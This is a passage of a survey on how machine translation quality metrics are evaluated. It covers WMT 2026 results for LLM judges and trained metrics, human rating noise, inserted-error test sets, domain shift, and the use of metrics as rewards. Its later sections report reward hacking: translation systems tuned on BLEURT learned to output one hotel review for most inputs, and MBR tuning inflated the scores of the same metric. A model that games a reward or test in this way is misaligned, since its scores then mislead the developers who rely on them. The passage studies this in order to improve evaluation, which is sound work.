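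*Hy-MT3* states that all LLM-based evaluators clearly outperformed the conventional metrics, but gemba-poly scored below chrF at both levels. Tencent's own judge, TransRubric, scored 0.744 at the segment level in the same report, but Tencent ran it outside the blind contest. Its underlying model was Gemini 3.6 Flash, so the relevant comparison is with the plain Gemini judge, which scored 0.008 lower.

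The LLM judges didn't necessarily win because of their size. The conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page lists the official findings with the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues also found in *CompactQE* that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters ranked systems better than trained metrics did. Those models are not much larger than xCOMET-XXL, which has 10.7 billion parameters, so trained metrics are losing the advantage of needing less compute.

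Commercial models can be economical too. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) describes an entry that asked GPT-5.4 for only a score, with no reasoning or list of errors. The entry used 68.2 million input tokens and 10.7 million output tokens for the whole test set.

### Explanations for the 2026 result

The segment-level figures for 2025 and 2026 aren't comparable because WMT used Pairwise Difference Pearson in 2026. This measure takes pairs of translations that a rater saw on the same screen and correlates the metric's score differences with the rater's. In the example above, the judge's tie becomes a difference of 0 where the rater had 8, which is a small error. LLM judges are therefore penalized much less for giving round scores than they were in 2025.

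The new measure can't explain the whole lead, because gemba-poly was scored the same way and still did worse than chrF. Better models probably account for some of the lead, since gemba-poly runs on Llama 3.3, a much older model than Gemini 3.6 Flash or GPT-5.6 Sol, though gemba-poly's prompt may also have been worse.

The 2026 references were weaker than those of earlier years. Most earlier references were human translations written from scratch, but the 2026 references were machine translations that people had corrected or a program had selected. Kanojia and colleagues built the program-selected kind, called pseudo-references, for 16 language pairs, including five of the eight priority pairs. Some of the 16 also had references with human involvement.

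Seven models translated each document, using up to five prompts, and three trained metrics scored the results. A program then picked one translation per document as the pseudo-reference, mainly by its MetricX-24 score, and replaced a few poor ones with versions edited by GPT-5.5. Pseudo-references from the strongest models were about as good as the translations from the best systems in the contest, while the others were up to 17 points worse on the human rating scale.

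Poor references should hurt overlap metrics most, and they did in the 2025 data. Lavie and colleagues compared language pairs in which people had ranked the reference first with pairs in which they had ranked it in the middle. chrF's system-level result was 0.152 lower with the weaker references, and COMET-22's was 0.043 lower. Several LLM judges that don't use references did better on those pairs.

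A reference made from machine output can also favour certain systems. If the reference began as a translation by GPT-5.5, another GPT-5.5 translation will tend to share more words with it than an equally good translation by a different model.

These problems probably lowered the results of chrF and BERTScore. COMETKiwi-22 doesn't use a reference, so they can't explain why it had the lowest segment-level score in the table. The leading LLM judges didn't use a reference either.

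COMET-22's encoder was trained on about 100 languages, but not on Northern Sámi, which has little data. Northern Sámi appears in only one of the eight priority pairs, and each pair counts equally. To account for Gemini's entire 0.126 lead over COMET-22, Gemini's correlation on that pair alone would have to be about 1.0 higher. Most of the other target languages, such as German and Japanese, have plenty of data.

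LLM judges had difficulty with Northern Sámi too. Garland and Berger don't speak the language and had no rated translations, so they made their own test data from 2,000 segments. They left half unchanged and damaged the rest with omissions, random words, punctuation errors and pieces of the source. These synthetic errors helped them choose the prompt for an LLM judge, although they warn that this data is a poor substitute for real ratings.

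The contrastive ESA rating protocol was new in 2026, so no metric had much data of this kind to learn from. COMET-22 learned from DA ratings and can't adapt to the new scale without new training, whereas a developer can describe the scale in an LLM judge's prompt. This may have helped the LLM judges.

The protocol may also have raised the correlations of all metrics, because it makes the ratings less noisy. In the trials by Zouhar and colleagues, two raters differed by 20.0 points on average when they saw one translation at a time, and by 17.0 when they saw three. However, the lower noise doesn't explain why LLM judges gained more than chrF.

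The published excerpt compares LLM judges from 2026 with trained metrics that are three or four years older. COMET-22 and COMETKiwi-22 date from 2022, and xCOMET from 2023. All three were trained mainly on ratings of single sentences, while the 2026 texts are longer. MetricX was not on the organisers' list of planned baselines, and the conference programme lists no MetricX paper among those on metrics.

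It is hard to say how much a newer trained metric would have narrowed the gap. MetricX-25 was no better than COMET-22 on individual texts in 2025, despite its larger base model and newer ratings, but MetricX-24 was clearly better than xCOMET-XL on the same year's translations. The excerpt also leaves out YiSi-1, the best metric on individual texts in 2025, although WMT26 had planned to include it.

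The most likely explanation is a combination of better LLM judges, a measure that penalises ties less, and the lack of recent trained metrics. Applying the 2025 measure to the 2026 ratings would show how much of the change came from the measure.

### How much human raters disagree

Considerable noise in the human ratings limits how well any metric can do. For *Hy-MT3*, ten professional annotators each used a 0–100 scale to score 651 translations between Chinese and English, three for each of 217 source texts. The standard deviation of a translation's ten scores averaged 15.6 points. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, two annotators would typically differ by about 18 points, which matches the trials of contrastive ESA.

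TransRubric scored every translation ten times, this time using two open models, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points. *Hy-MT3* takes this as evidence that TransRubric is far more consistent than people, but it compares repeated runs of one judge with ratings by ten different people. The runs should be compared with repeated ratings by one person. In the main trial by Zouhar and colleagues, raters who scored the same translation twice differed from themselves by 8 to 14 points. TransRubric's standard deviation corresponds to a difference of about 4 points between two runs, so it still looks more consistent, but by less than *Hy-MT3*'s comparison suggests. This consistency doesn't show that its scores are accurate, because it could make the same mistake every time.

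The second part of the experiment tested accuracy. Each annotator and the judge had to choose the better of two translations of the same source, for 651 pairs in all. Experts determined the correct answers by revising the ten annotators' scores and averaging them.

| Rater | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Best annotator | 61.3% |
| Second and third annotators | 60.4% and 60.1% |
| TransRubric | 59.9% |
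| Average of the ten annotators | 54.7% |

TransRubric did better than seven of the ten people, even though the correct answers were based on the people's scores. With 651 pairs, the margin of error is about four points, so its exact rank is uncertain. The low human average is more striking, because guessing would get about half of the pairs right if there were no ties. The average may be low because the three translations of each source were very close in quality.

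System rankings are more stable because they average many ratings, but they still depend on which texts people rate. Zouhar and colleagues ranked systems using random subsets of their ratings. For the version with three translations on the screen, these rankings had an average tau of 0.81 with the full ranking.

Whether automatic metrics have reached human level depends on the task:

- **Ranking systems:** Guttmann and colleagues report that their small LLM judges agreed with human ratings better than human annotators agreed with each other.
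- **Marking errors:** On the 2025 ESA data, *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that people agreed with each other significantly better than LLMs agreed with people about which words were wrong.
- **Marking errors like an expert:** *Beyond Prompts* (2026) reports expert-level detection of error spans for its best LLM judge, at about a twentieth of the cost of expert annotation. The main data there is English–Russian and uses a more detailed protocol, which may explain the different conclusion.
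- **Spotting disasters:** Lavie and colleagues tested how well a second human rater and the metrics could find translations that the first rater had scored below 10. In Serbian, where some systems wrote in the wrong alphabet, the second rater reached an F1 of 86%, GPT-4.1 74%, MetricX-25 49% and chrF 17%. In Icelandic, GPT-4.1 did better than the second rater, with 54% against 46%.

Given these results, the 0.736 for Gemini 3.6 Flash may be close to the highest value that the ratings allow, or it may leave room for improvement. A second rater's score on the same measure would settle this, but Tencent's table doesn't include one.

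### Adequacy, fluency and the ranking of metrics

Raters also differ in how much they value adequacy (how much of the source's meaning a translation conveys) and fluency (how natural it sounds). ESA and contrastive ESA combine both in one number, so each rater has to decide how to balance them.

Suppose a German sentence says that a museum reopened on Monday. One system writes "On Monday has the museum again opened", which is accurate but clumsy. Another writes "The museum reopened on Friday", which is fluent but wrong. Let their adequacy be 95 and 50 and their fluency 40 and 100. If a rater gives adequacy the weight w, the overall score is

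score = w × adequacy + (1 − w) × fluency

With w = 0.8, the clumsy translation scores higher, 84 to 60. With w = 0.4, the wrong one scores higher, 80 to 62. The order changes when w is about 0.57. A metric that mainly detects changes of meaning ranks the two translations as the first rater does, and one that mainly detects awkward wording ranks them as the second does. If a test set contains many such pairs, the raters' priorities can decide which metric ranks first.

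The choice of translation systems can have the same effect. A metric that focuses on meaning has an advantage if all the systems write fluently, because most of the differences between them are then in adequacy. If some systems write badly, a metric can do well just by detecting clumsy text. In 2025, Sentinel-cand scored translations without the source or the reference, so it could not directly check their meaning. It still reached 0.494 on individual texts, slightly more than GPT-4.1. When Lavie and colleagues left out the systems that developers had probably tuned on metrics, its system-level result rose from 0.572 to 0.684, the largest gain of any entry.

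One remedy is to rate the two qualities separately, as *Beyond Prompts* does, so that users can choose their own balance. According to the programme on Machine Translate, Shayegh and Kazemi presented another at the 2026 conference, a method that lets researchers adjust the balance through a parameter when they compare metrics.

Synthetic errors also influence whether a metric favours adequacy or fluency. Wrong numbers and negations train it to check adequacy, while repeated words and broken grammar train it to check fluency. If a type of error is missing from the training data, the metric can miss many cases of it. When Kanojia and colleagues first selected pseudo-references with MetricX-24 and CometKiwi-XL, 54 of the 198 translations that should have been in Kazakh were in another language, nearly always Russian. MetricX-24's synthetic examples include fluent text unrelated to the source,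 but a good translation into the wrong language is fluent and also keeps the source's meaning.

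## Tests with deliberately inserted errors

To find which errors a metric fails to detect, researchers insert one known error into a good text and score both versions with the metric. The damaged version should score lower, and a serious error should lower the score more than a trivial one. Correlation with human ratings doesn't show which errors a metric misses. For example, a metric could fail to detect any wrong numbers, but if only one rated translation in a hundred contained one, this would hardly lower its correlation.

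These tests don't measure how often real systems make each error. They also don't measure how much each error matters to readers, unless people rate the damage too. A metric can therefore do better on inserted errors without agreeing any better with people, as MetricX-23 did after training on synthetic examples.

### Comparing a metric's drop with a human penalty

Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, tested 25 metrics on six tasks. They wrote 34 templates, most of which damage one particular quality of a text, and applied them to references. Fifteen computer science graduates then gave each template a penalty from 0 to 10 for how much it changes a sentence. The test compares this penalty with the drop in the metric's score:

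s = (h(p̂) − h(p)) − (f(p̂) − f(p))

Here p is the original text, p̂ is the damaged text, h is the human score and f is the metric's score, both scaled from 0 to 1. If people deduct 0.8 for an inserted "not" and the metric deducts 0.1, s is −0.8 + 0.1 = −0.7, so the metric is far too lenient. Some templates make harmless changes, such as "2 hours" to "two hours", and a good metric should deduct nothing for them.

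The metrics missed different errors in each task:

- **Translation:** BERTScore, BLEURT and MoverScore (which also compares word vectors) deducted much less than people for negations, antonyms, and changed names or numbers.
- **Dialogue:** No metric reacted to generic replies such as "I'm sorry, can you repeat?"
- **Question generation:** Most metrics overlooked a missing question word, as in "Was he born?" for "When was he born?"
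- **Data descriptions:** Most overlooked random added text and missing names.
- **Summaries:** Most overlooked reordered sentences, repetition, and pronouns that no longer had a clear meaning.

BERTScore, BLEURT and MoverScore were among the metrics that correlated best with human ratings in the same study, so a metric with a relatively good correlation may still fail to detect a negation.

However, the formula can make a metric look too lenient even if it ranks every error correctly. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022) points out that some metrics use only a narrow part of their scale, so all their score drops are small. The human penalties are also rough, because each one covers a whole template, and dropping a word does more harm in some sentences than in others.

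### Events in the wrong order

*MISMATCH* charts how its error types correlate with the scores of existing metrics. Events in the wrong order correlate positively with most metrics, meaning that pairs with this error tend to score highly. In the paper's example, the reference reads "The police arrested the suspect then he was taken to prison", and the candidate puts prison before the arrest. The candidate still contains 10 of the reference's 11 words, so a metric that counts shared words would penalize it only slightly.

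Repetition correlates strongly with n-gram metrics, probably because a candidate that repeats itself can contain the entire reference. Added information correlates negatively with most metrics.

These correlations are weaker evidence than a comparison of two versions of the same sentence. They seem to compare pairs with one type of error to pairs with other types, so wrong-order pairs may score highly only because the other templates change more words. A metric could still score the correct order higher than the wrong one.

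### DEMETR and the severity of errors

In *DEMETR*, Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) made that direct comparison for translation. They started with 1,000 machine translations into English from ten languages, corrected the worst ones, and inserted one error at a time. This produced about 31,000 examples covering 35 types of change, including a few extreme ones such as an empty text. Many of the errors were generated with rules or GPT-3 and checked by people, who wrote others by hand. A replacement number had to be plausible, so a month could only become another number from 1 to 12.

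The table shows the percentage of cases in which each metric gave the damaged translation a lower score. Ties count as failures. Prism uses a translation model as a paraphraser and needs no human ratings. The two metrics with "QE" in their names are reference-free.

| Metric | Critical errors | Major errors | Minor errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 80.3 | 83.4 | 72.5 |
| chrF | 91.1 | 90.9 | 81.2 |
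| BERTScore | 98.1 | 96.2 | 98.5 |
| BLEURT-20 | 98.8 | 95.6 | 98.0 |
| COMET | 96.2 | 93.0 | 93.5 |
| Prism | 98.7 | 97.5 | 99.4 |
| COMET-QE | 84.5 | 76.7 | 89.9 |
| Prism-QE | 96.7 | 95.7 | 99.2 |

BLEURT-20 is the only metric here trained on synthetic errors in a stage like the one described earlier, and it did no better overall than BERTScore or Prism. Metrics therefore did not need training on synthetic errors to detect these errors in 2022.

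COMET-QE did worst of the neural metrics. When the alternative was a translation of a different sentence, it scored the correct translation higher only about half the time. In 88% of cases, it scored a sentence higher without its final full stop. It was also poor at detecting changed numbers and genders.

BERTScore's 98% on critical errors may seem to contradict Sai and colleagues, but accuracy gives full credit for any drop, however small. Karpinska and colleagues therefore also measured the size of the drop, relative to the drop for an empty text:

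z = (score of original − score of damaged version) / (score of original − score of empty text)

If the three scores are 0.90, 0.87 and 0.30, z is 0.03 / 0.60, or 0.05. Dividing by each metric's own range largely avoids the problem of narrow scales. It also changes an earlier finding by Sai and colleagues, who concluded that BERTScore penalizes jumbled word order too little. Relative to its own range, BERTScore reacted strongly to shuffled words.

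The relative drops often didn't match the severity of the error:

- For BERTScore, z was 0.044 for a wrong number and 0.33 for a sentence in lower case, so the capital letters cost over seven times as much.
- For COMET-QE, z was 0.16 for a negation and also for a wrong name, but 0.41 for two swapped words and at least 0.46 for a repeated word.
- Across the neural metrics, z was at most 0.07 for a wrong number, and between 0.086 and 0.72 for a word repeated four times.

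This matters when a metric is used to choose between two imperfect translations. A metric that penalizes errors as BERTScore does may score a tidy sentence with the wrong year above a correct one in lower case. However, Karpinska and colleagues assigned severity by error type, without collecting ratings for each sentence, so every pronoun of the wrong gender counts as critical and every missing conjunction as minor.

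### ACES and translations that need the source

*DEMETR* compares a translation with a damaged copy of itself. *ACES* is often harder because the better translation also has flaws or is a paraphrase. Its 36,476 examples cover 146 language pairs and 68 kinds of error, mostly accuracy errors.

| What the metric has to recognise | Reference | Better translation | Worse translation |
|---|---|---|---|
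| Antonym | I hated every bit of school! | I loathed every bit of school! | I loved every bit of school! |
| Gender, marked only in the German source | The manager fired the baker. | The same, with "female baker" | The same, with "male baker" |
| Word sense, where the source has "Brühe" (broth) | What does "stock" mean? | What does "vegetable stock" mean? | What does "penny stock" mean? |
| Entailment | A man was murdered. | A man died. | A man was attacked. |

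In the baker and stock examples, the reference fits both translations, so a metric that compares them only with the reference can't do better than chance. After testing the metrics submitted to WMT in 2022, *ACES* recommended giving the source more weight, relying less on shared words, and combining metrics with different strengths.

Another group of examples tests whether metrics detect translations in the wrong language, such as Catalan instead of Spanish. *ACES* included these examples because the multilingual encoders behind many metrics don't receive a language label. Metrics still have this problem and have selected Russian translations for WMT's Kazakh references.

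Some of the labels are debatable, so a metric that disagrees with them isn't necessarily wrong. Readers might well prefer "attacked" to "died" as a translation of "murdered", since "attacked" at least conveys violence. In another example, made automatically with a dictionary of word relations, the supposed error is "male offspring" for "son", which is clumsy but accurate.

### WMT's challenge sets in 2025

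WMT introduced challenge sets for metrics in 2021, according to the 2023 paper on *ACES*. One group of researchers submits difficult examples, the metric developers score them, and the first group analyses the scores. Lavie and colleagues describe four sets from 2025. One of them, SSA-MTE, consists of real translations involving African languages, with human ratings. The other three test specific weaknesses:

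- **CoDrift** has 3,326 translations that start faithfully and then continue with fluent but irrelevant text, written by a language model. Reference-free metrics such as COMETKiwi and MetricX often gave them high scores.
- **GAMBIT+** has about 289,000 items with two translations each, one masculine and one feminine, of a source that leaves a worker's gender open.
- **MSLC25** is a small set that includes empty texts, mixed languages and output from weak translation systems. Some metrics gave unexpected scores to empty texts.

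Unlike tests that insert errors, GAMBIT+ compares masculine and feminine versions of the same text, neither of which contains an error. A fair metric should therefore score them about equally, but all ten metrics analysed showed statistically significant differences. The average normalised gap was over 100% for UvA-MT, a prompted language model, and over 70% for rankedCOMET, a trained encoder. It was under 4% for the Polycand metrics, which are also trained encoders, so large gaps are avoidable. Most metrics scored the masculine version higher overall, but often scored the feminine one higher for jobs such as nursing and cleaning.

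WMT's ratings would be unlikely to reveal this bias, because the translations being compared differ in many ways and a preference for one gender would add only a little noise.

### Equal errors in nine languages

Developers of multilingual systems often average a metric's scores over all target languages. *XQ-MEval* (2026) tests whether metrics give equal scores to translations with equal errors in different languages. GPT-4o inserted major errors into reference translations in nine languages, from German and Chinese to Lao and Sinhala, of the same 102 English sentences. The errors were additions, omissions, mistranslations and untranslated phrases. Native speakers discarded faulty insertions, and a program then combined up to five errors in one translation. Under MQM, a translation with three of these errors has a penalty of 15 in every language.

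The measure of inconsistency is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the nine languages' average scores divided by their mean. Ideally, it would be zero.

| Metric | One error | Three errors | Five errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 7.6% | 12.0% | 16.2% |
| BLEURT-20 | 1.6% | 7.3% | 13.8% |
| COMET-22 | 2.5% | 5.1% | 7.6% |
| COMETKiwi-22 | 2.4% | 2.7% | 3.8% |
| xCOMET-XL | 10.0% | 20.5% | 28.7% |
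| MetricX-23 | 22.8% | 23.8% | 24.0% |

The table doesn't reliably show which metric is fairest, because the coefficient depends on where a metric's scale starts. MetricX gives penalties that start at 0, so its mean is small when there are few errors, and dividing by a small mean gives a large percentage. For metrics whose scores fall as quality drops, part of the increase from left to right also comes from a shrinking mean. But *XQ-MEval* also plots the scores themselves, and the gaps between languages widen as errors accumulate.

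Some of this inconsistency is harmless. If a metric gives every Lao translation 0.1 less than a German one, all systems lose the same amount and their ranking stays the same. But the ranking can change if an error lowers the score more in one language than in another, say by 0.10 in German and 0.05 in Lao. A system that makes one fewer error than another in German and one more in Lao will then score higher, although both make the same number of errors in total.

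*XQ-MEval* proposes to subtract each language's mean from the scores and divide by that language's standard deviation before averaging. This raised COMET-22's tau modestly, from 0.89 to 0.93 on artificial systems assembled from all nine languages and from 0.42 to 0.48 on individual translations. The correction and the test use the same collection of inserted errors, so the benefit on real systems could be smaller. The paper also assumes that corresponding damaged translations are equally good across languages, since nobody rated them to check whether, for example, an untranslated English phrase bothers Lao readers as much as German readers.

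### Replacing human ratings with levels of damage

For most languages and tasks there are no human ratings with which to compare metrics. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* tests whether the damage levels described earlier, from 0 for a paraphrase to 5 for a severe hallucination, can take their place. The method has three steps:

1. Compute each metric's Spearman correlation with the damage levels.
2. Compute each metric's Spearman correlation with human ratings of real output.
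3. Correlate the two lists. The result, called the meta-correlation, is 1 if both methods rank the metrics identically.

Seven metrics took part, each with several settings, and three open language models produced the damage with two kinds of prompt. The results depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Meta-correlation |
|---|---|
| Answers to questions in Czech and Slovak | 0.77 to 0.96 |
| Answers to questions in English (MOCHA) | 0.21 to 0.87 |
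| Summaries | from 0.04 with Llama 3.3 70B to 0.83 with Qwen 3 30B |
| Translation, Czech–Ukrainian | 0.79 to 0.95 |
| Translation, English–Czech | 0.28 to 0.49 |
| Translation, English–Icelandic | 0.27 to 0.51 |

The high figures for Czech–Ukrainian are partly an artefact of ROUGE, whose standard version discards Cyrillic letters. It therefore fails on both the damaged and the real translations, and any method would rank it near the bottom. The other two translation results are too low to rely on when choosing a metric. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* suggests that English–Czech is difficult because the systems are all good. Their real mistakes probably cover only a small part of the range from paraphrase to hallucination, so a metric can order the damage levels well and still fail to tell good translations apart.

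Even a high meta-correlation may be less useful than it looks, because the ranked list includes several settings of the same metric. BLEU, for example, does steadily worse as it matches longer runs of words. Ordering the versions of BLEU correctly raises the meta-correlation but doesn't help a developer choose between BLEURT and COMET.

The Northern Sámi test data that Garland and Berger made for WMT's 2026 contest shows the same limits. On their randomly damaged segments, commercial models did better than NorMistral-11B, a smaller open model that they prompted in Norwegian. They note that this could be because they had developed the prompt for the commercial models, or because the data was so arbitrary. They also couldn't tell whether the newest models handle such languages better than slightly older ones, so they entered one version of each.

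### When the test resembles the training data

A metric trained on rule-made errors can pass a test made with similar rules simply because it recognises the kinds of errors those rules produce. *MISMATCH* would have this problem with the test by Sai and colleagues, because its templates follow their approach and both studies insert errors into text from SQuAD, WebNLG and MSCOCO. A good result on that test would add little evidence beyond *MISMATCH*'s high accuracy on its own held-out errors.

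The overlap can be less obvious. BLEURT's synthetic stage includes truncated and empty sentences, and *DEMETR* measures every other error relative to an empty text. If a metric has learned to give empty text an extremely low score, the denominator in z is larger, and the metric looks less sensitive to all other errors. The overlap is complete for xCOMET, whose developers trained it on *DEMETR* itself.

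Researchers have several ways to reduce the problem, none of which solves it completely:

- **Using different texts.** *ACES* avoids WMT's rated data, and *DEMETR* uses only the test portions of its sources. This keeps a metric from recognising the sentences, but it may still recognise the kind of error. Both also draw on a collection called FLORES, so xCOMET may have trained on some sentences that are in *ACES*.
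- **Using different methods.** People wrote some of the errors in *DEMETR* and *ACES* by hand, which makes it harder for a metric to succeed by detecting traces of a template.
- **Using new tests.** A new challenge set can't be in the training data of existing metrics. This protection is temporary, since *ACES* was already public when its creators entered it again in 2023.
- **Separating the models.** *LLM as a Meta-Judge* considers circularity most serious when the same language model inserts the errors and judges them. It has no LLM judges among its metrics.

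Some examples in *ACES* use errors that a translation system made rather than errors produced by a template. The researchers searched machine translations for phrases that the system had left untranslated, then repaired them to make the better version. This takes much more work, because someone who knows the language has to find and fix every mistake, and *ACES* has such examples for only four language pairs.

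## Agreement on new kinds of text and when systems are optimised for the score

A metric's scores may match human ratings on one set of translations but not on another. The second set may cover a subject or language that was rare in the metric's training data. Translations also change when developers use the metric to improve their systems, because the systems then learn to produce whatever gets a high score.

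### Ratings of medical translations

WMT reuses some kinds of text every year, especially news, so a metric trained on older WMT ratings has already learned from texts like those in the next test. Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, tested metrics on biomedical abstracts instead. They collected about 25,000 MQM ratings of translations from 21 systems in 11 language pairs. They also commissioned new references, because the people who wrote the original abstracts may not have been native speakers or may have used machine translation.

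In the medical set, 72% of the segments had no errors, compared with 45% in WMT's 2022 data, but the average penalty for a segment with errors was almost twice as high (7.6 against 4.1).

Such differences affect every metric's correlation, so comparing tau across the two sets would be misleading. Zouhar and colleagues therefore measured each metric's lead over the average of the overlap metrics BLEU, chrF and TER (which counts the edits needed to turn the candidate into the reference). Metrics trained on human ratings, such as COMET and BLEURT, had a much smaller lead on medical texts than on WMT texts, and some fell behind the overlap metrics. The lead did not shrink in this way for BERTScore and Prism, which use no ratings.

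This method assumes that overlap metrics work equally well on both kinds of text. Medical writing has many fixed terms, so shared words might be more informative there, which would reduce every other metric's lead over the overlap metrics. But BERTScore and Prism kept their leads, so this can't be the whole explanation. COMET was still the best metric on the medical texts, so the results are no reason to go back to BLEU.

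To find the cause, the researchers retrained COMET and tested it at several stages. After one pass through WMT's DA ratings, tau was 0.324 on WMT texts and 0.282 on medical ones. Eight further passes through MQM ratings left tau almost unchanged on WMT texts and lowered it to 0.270 on medical ones. COMET was therefore weaker on medical texts from the start, rather than losing an ability it had gained earlier in training. Pretraining its encoder further on medical text didn't help COMET, though it did improve BERTScore, which uses the same encoder.

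Adding 1,000 ratings of medical texts to COMET's training data raised its tau on such texts from 0.287 to 0.313, and with 6,000 it reached 0.328. Ratings of news, however, made SEScore2 worse at judging talks.

Synthetic errors might be a cheaper way to adapt a metric to a new kind of text. Training on captions with synthetic errors greatly improved SEScore on captions, but the medical study didn't try this. BLEURT's synthetic training stage made it more robust when its human-rated examples were mostly bad translations, but that test changed the quality of the text rather than its subject.

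### Poetry, speech and rare languages

For many other kinds of text, nobody knows how well metrics work. *Beyond Literal Mapping* (2026) points out that most test sets for metrics contain literal or formal texts. Two exceptions are a set of 100 translations of Chinese poetry and one of 300 translations of Chinese web novels. With 100 independent texts, a correlation of almost 0.2 could arise by chance, so these sets can reveal only large differences between metrics.

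Speech causes a different problem. In Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, the source for speech is an automatic transcript, which can contain mistakes. Suppose a speaker mentions the museum's new wing and the transcript has "ring". A system that uses the accompanying video may translate "wing" correctly, but a metric that compares its translation with the transcript will count the correct word as an error.

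The organisers used only chrF++, an overlap metric, for Bhojpuri and Maasai because the reliability of their usual metrics is unknown in these languages. They also warn that chrF++ has often correlated poorly with human ratings, so developers who work on such languages have to choose between a metric that nobody has properly tested on them and one with known weaknesses.

### Metrics as filters and rewards

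A metric can influence a translation system in three ways:

- **Filtering:** A program scores a large collection of translations, and developers train the system only on the best ones.
- **Choosing an output:** The system writes several candidates for each source and a program keeps the one with the highest score. If the metric needs a reference, the program can use the other candidates as references and pick the one that agrees with them best on average. This is called minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding.
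- **Rewarding:** In reinforcement learning, the system writes several candidates, and training makes those with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), by Google's Translate research team, describes a current example, a family of open translation models called TranslateGemma. Its developers used MetricX-24 at almost every stage. To choose source sentences, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash translate each candidate twice, once with its most likely wording and once with random sampling, and kept those for which sampling improved the MetricX score most. Gemini then generated 128 translations of each sentence, and the developers used MetricX to select the best for the training data.

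The next stage used five rewards: MetricX, a model that marks error spans, chrF, an LLM judge of naturalness and a general reward model. The developers then evaluated the result with both MetricX and COMET-22, which wasn't one of the rewards.

For the largest model, the average MetricX penalty fell from 4.04 to 3.09, and COMET-22 rose from 83.1 to 84.4. Professional translators using MQM confirmed most of the improvement, rating the new model clearly better than the original Gemma 3 on seven of ten language pairs. They rated the models about equal on the two pairs with German as the target, although the MetricX penalty for English–German had fallen from 1.63 to 1.19 on a different test set.

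On Japanese–English, the MQM penalty rose from 11.6 to 13.4 because the new model mistranslated more names. These extra errors are a plausible side effect of training on metric scores, since tests with inserted errors showed that several metrics deduct too little for wrong names. The report doesn't test that explanation.

### How selection inflates scores

A metric's score is m = q + e, where q is the quality of the text and e is the metric's error. A program that searches for the highest m will find texts with a high q, but also texts with a high e, which the metric overrates.

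Suppose q and e are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 3 points among the candidates for one source. The best-scoring of 20 candidates will be about 7.9 points above the average score. Choosing it improves the translation, but by only half as much as the increase in score.

Reinforcement learning carries a bigger risk because the system isn't limited to ordinary candidates. Over thousands of steps, it can move towards texts that no translator would write. The metric wasn't trained on rated examples of such texts, so e can be very large. *RIVAL* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning for translation, calls this reward hacking, the common term for when a system exploits flaws in the reward instead of getting better at the task.

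### A hotel review as the translation of everything

BLEURT is an extreme example. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained translation systems in the usual way, then fine-tuned them to score higher on one metric at a time, using 12 candidate translations for each source sentence.

When an English–German translation system was optimised for BLEURT-20, its BLEURT score rose by 15%, while its BLEU score fell to zero and its COMET and BERTScore results turned negative. The system had learned to write a clumsy German hotel review that praised the location and the helpful staff. It translated 689 of the 3,003 test sentences as this review, and another 386 as an almost identical one. BLEURT gave the review 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you."

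BARTScore had a similar flaw. The system trained on it often just repeated "Mallorca!" Training on COMET didn't cause a collapse, though BLEU fell by 15% on English–German. Training on BLEURT didn't cause one either when the target language was English.

Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the translation system's training data, which explains why the system wrote similar sentences but not why BLEURT scored them highly. They suggest that BLEURT's own training data, including its synthetic examples, may have contributed, but they didn't retrain BLEURT to check.

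Two changes to the translation system's training prevented the collapse. The first combined the BLEURT objective with the ordinary training loss, which rewards the exact words of the reference. The best results came when BLEURT had a weight of 0.4 or 0.6. The second averaged BLEURT with BERTScore or COMET, so that a text had to score well on both metrics.

Yan and colleagues measured the variety of the outputs by their entropy, which is 11.55 bits if all 3,003 translations are different. Training on BLEURT alone lowered it to 6.58 bits, about the same as if the system had used only 96 sentences equally often, and both averages brought it back to 11.55. The outputs became varied again and scored well on other metrics, but the study had no human ratings to show how good they were.

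### The same metric for tuning and testing

The damage is usually less obvious than a repeated hotel review. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) studies metric interference, in which developers tune and test a system with the same metric or related ones. In one experiment, a translation model wrote 20 candidates for each source, and MBR decoding with a metric selected one. The table shows the English–Chinese results, where lower MetricX scores are better.

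| How the output was chosen | chrF | COMET-22 | BLEURT | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, without a metric | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.40 |
| chrF | 43.45 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 1.42 |
| COMET-22 | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 1.30 |
| BLEURT | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 1.29 |

Each metric gave its highest score to the translations selected with it. COMET's gain of 1.16 points would normally mean that people prefer the new system in over 90% of comparisons, but that rule comes from systems that weren't tuned on COMET. BLEURT and chrF scored the translations selected with COMET lower than the greedy translations, while MetricX scored them higher, so it isn't clear from the metrics whether the translations improved.

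Filtering training data with a metric was less harmful. Pombal and colleagues trained three small models, each on 80,000 translations selected from a pool of 10 million using a different metric. Each metric favoured the model trained on its own selection, which made it hard to tell which of the three was best, but most metrics scored all three above a model trained on a random sample.

Interference also occurred in WMT's 2024 contest. Tower-v2, which used COMET to choose its outputs, ranked first in all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics, but not in human evaluation.

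Kocmi and colleagues published the automatic ranking for 2025 before the human ratings were ready, and gave a similar warning with it. The ranking combined three trained metrics and two LLM judges, and could favour systems that use metrics to choose among their outputs. Adding LLM judges reduced this risk but didn't remove it, because some teams had used rewards from the same kind of judge.

The English–Czech results show how far the two types of metric can diverge. Laniqo ranked just ahead of Claude 4 in the combined ranking. It had the second-highest xCOMET score, 0.608 against Claude's 0.522, but the GPT-4.1 judge gave it 69.9 out of 100, against 83.0 for Claude, and scored at least 29 systems higher. Tuning on trained metrics would produce this pattern, although the ranking doesn't list which systems were tuned this way.

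### Whether synthetic errors protect a metric

None of these studies trains the same metric with and without synthetic errors and then optimises a translation system against each version. That would be the direct test. The available evidence suggests that synthetic errors don't give general protection:

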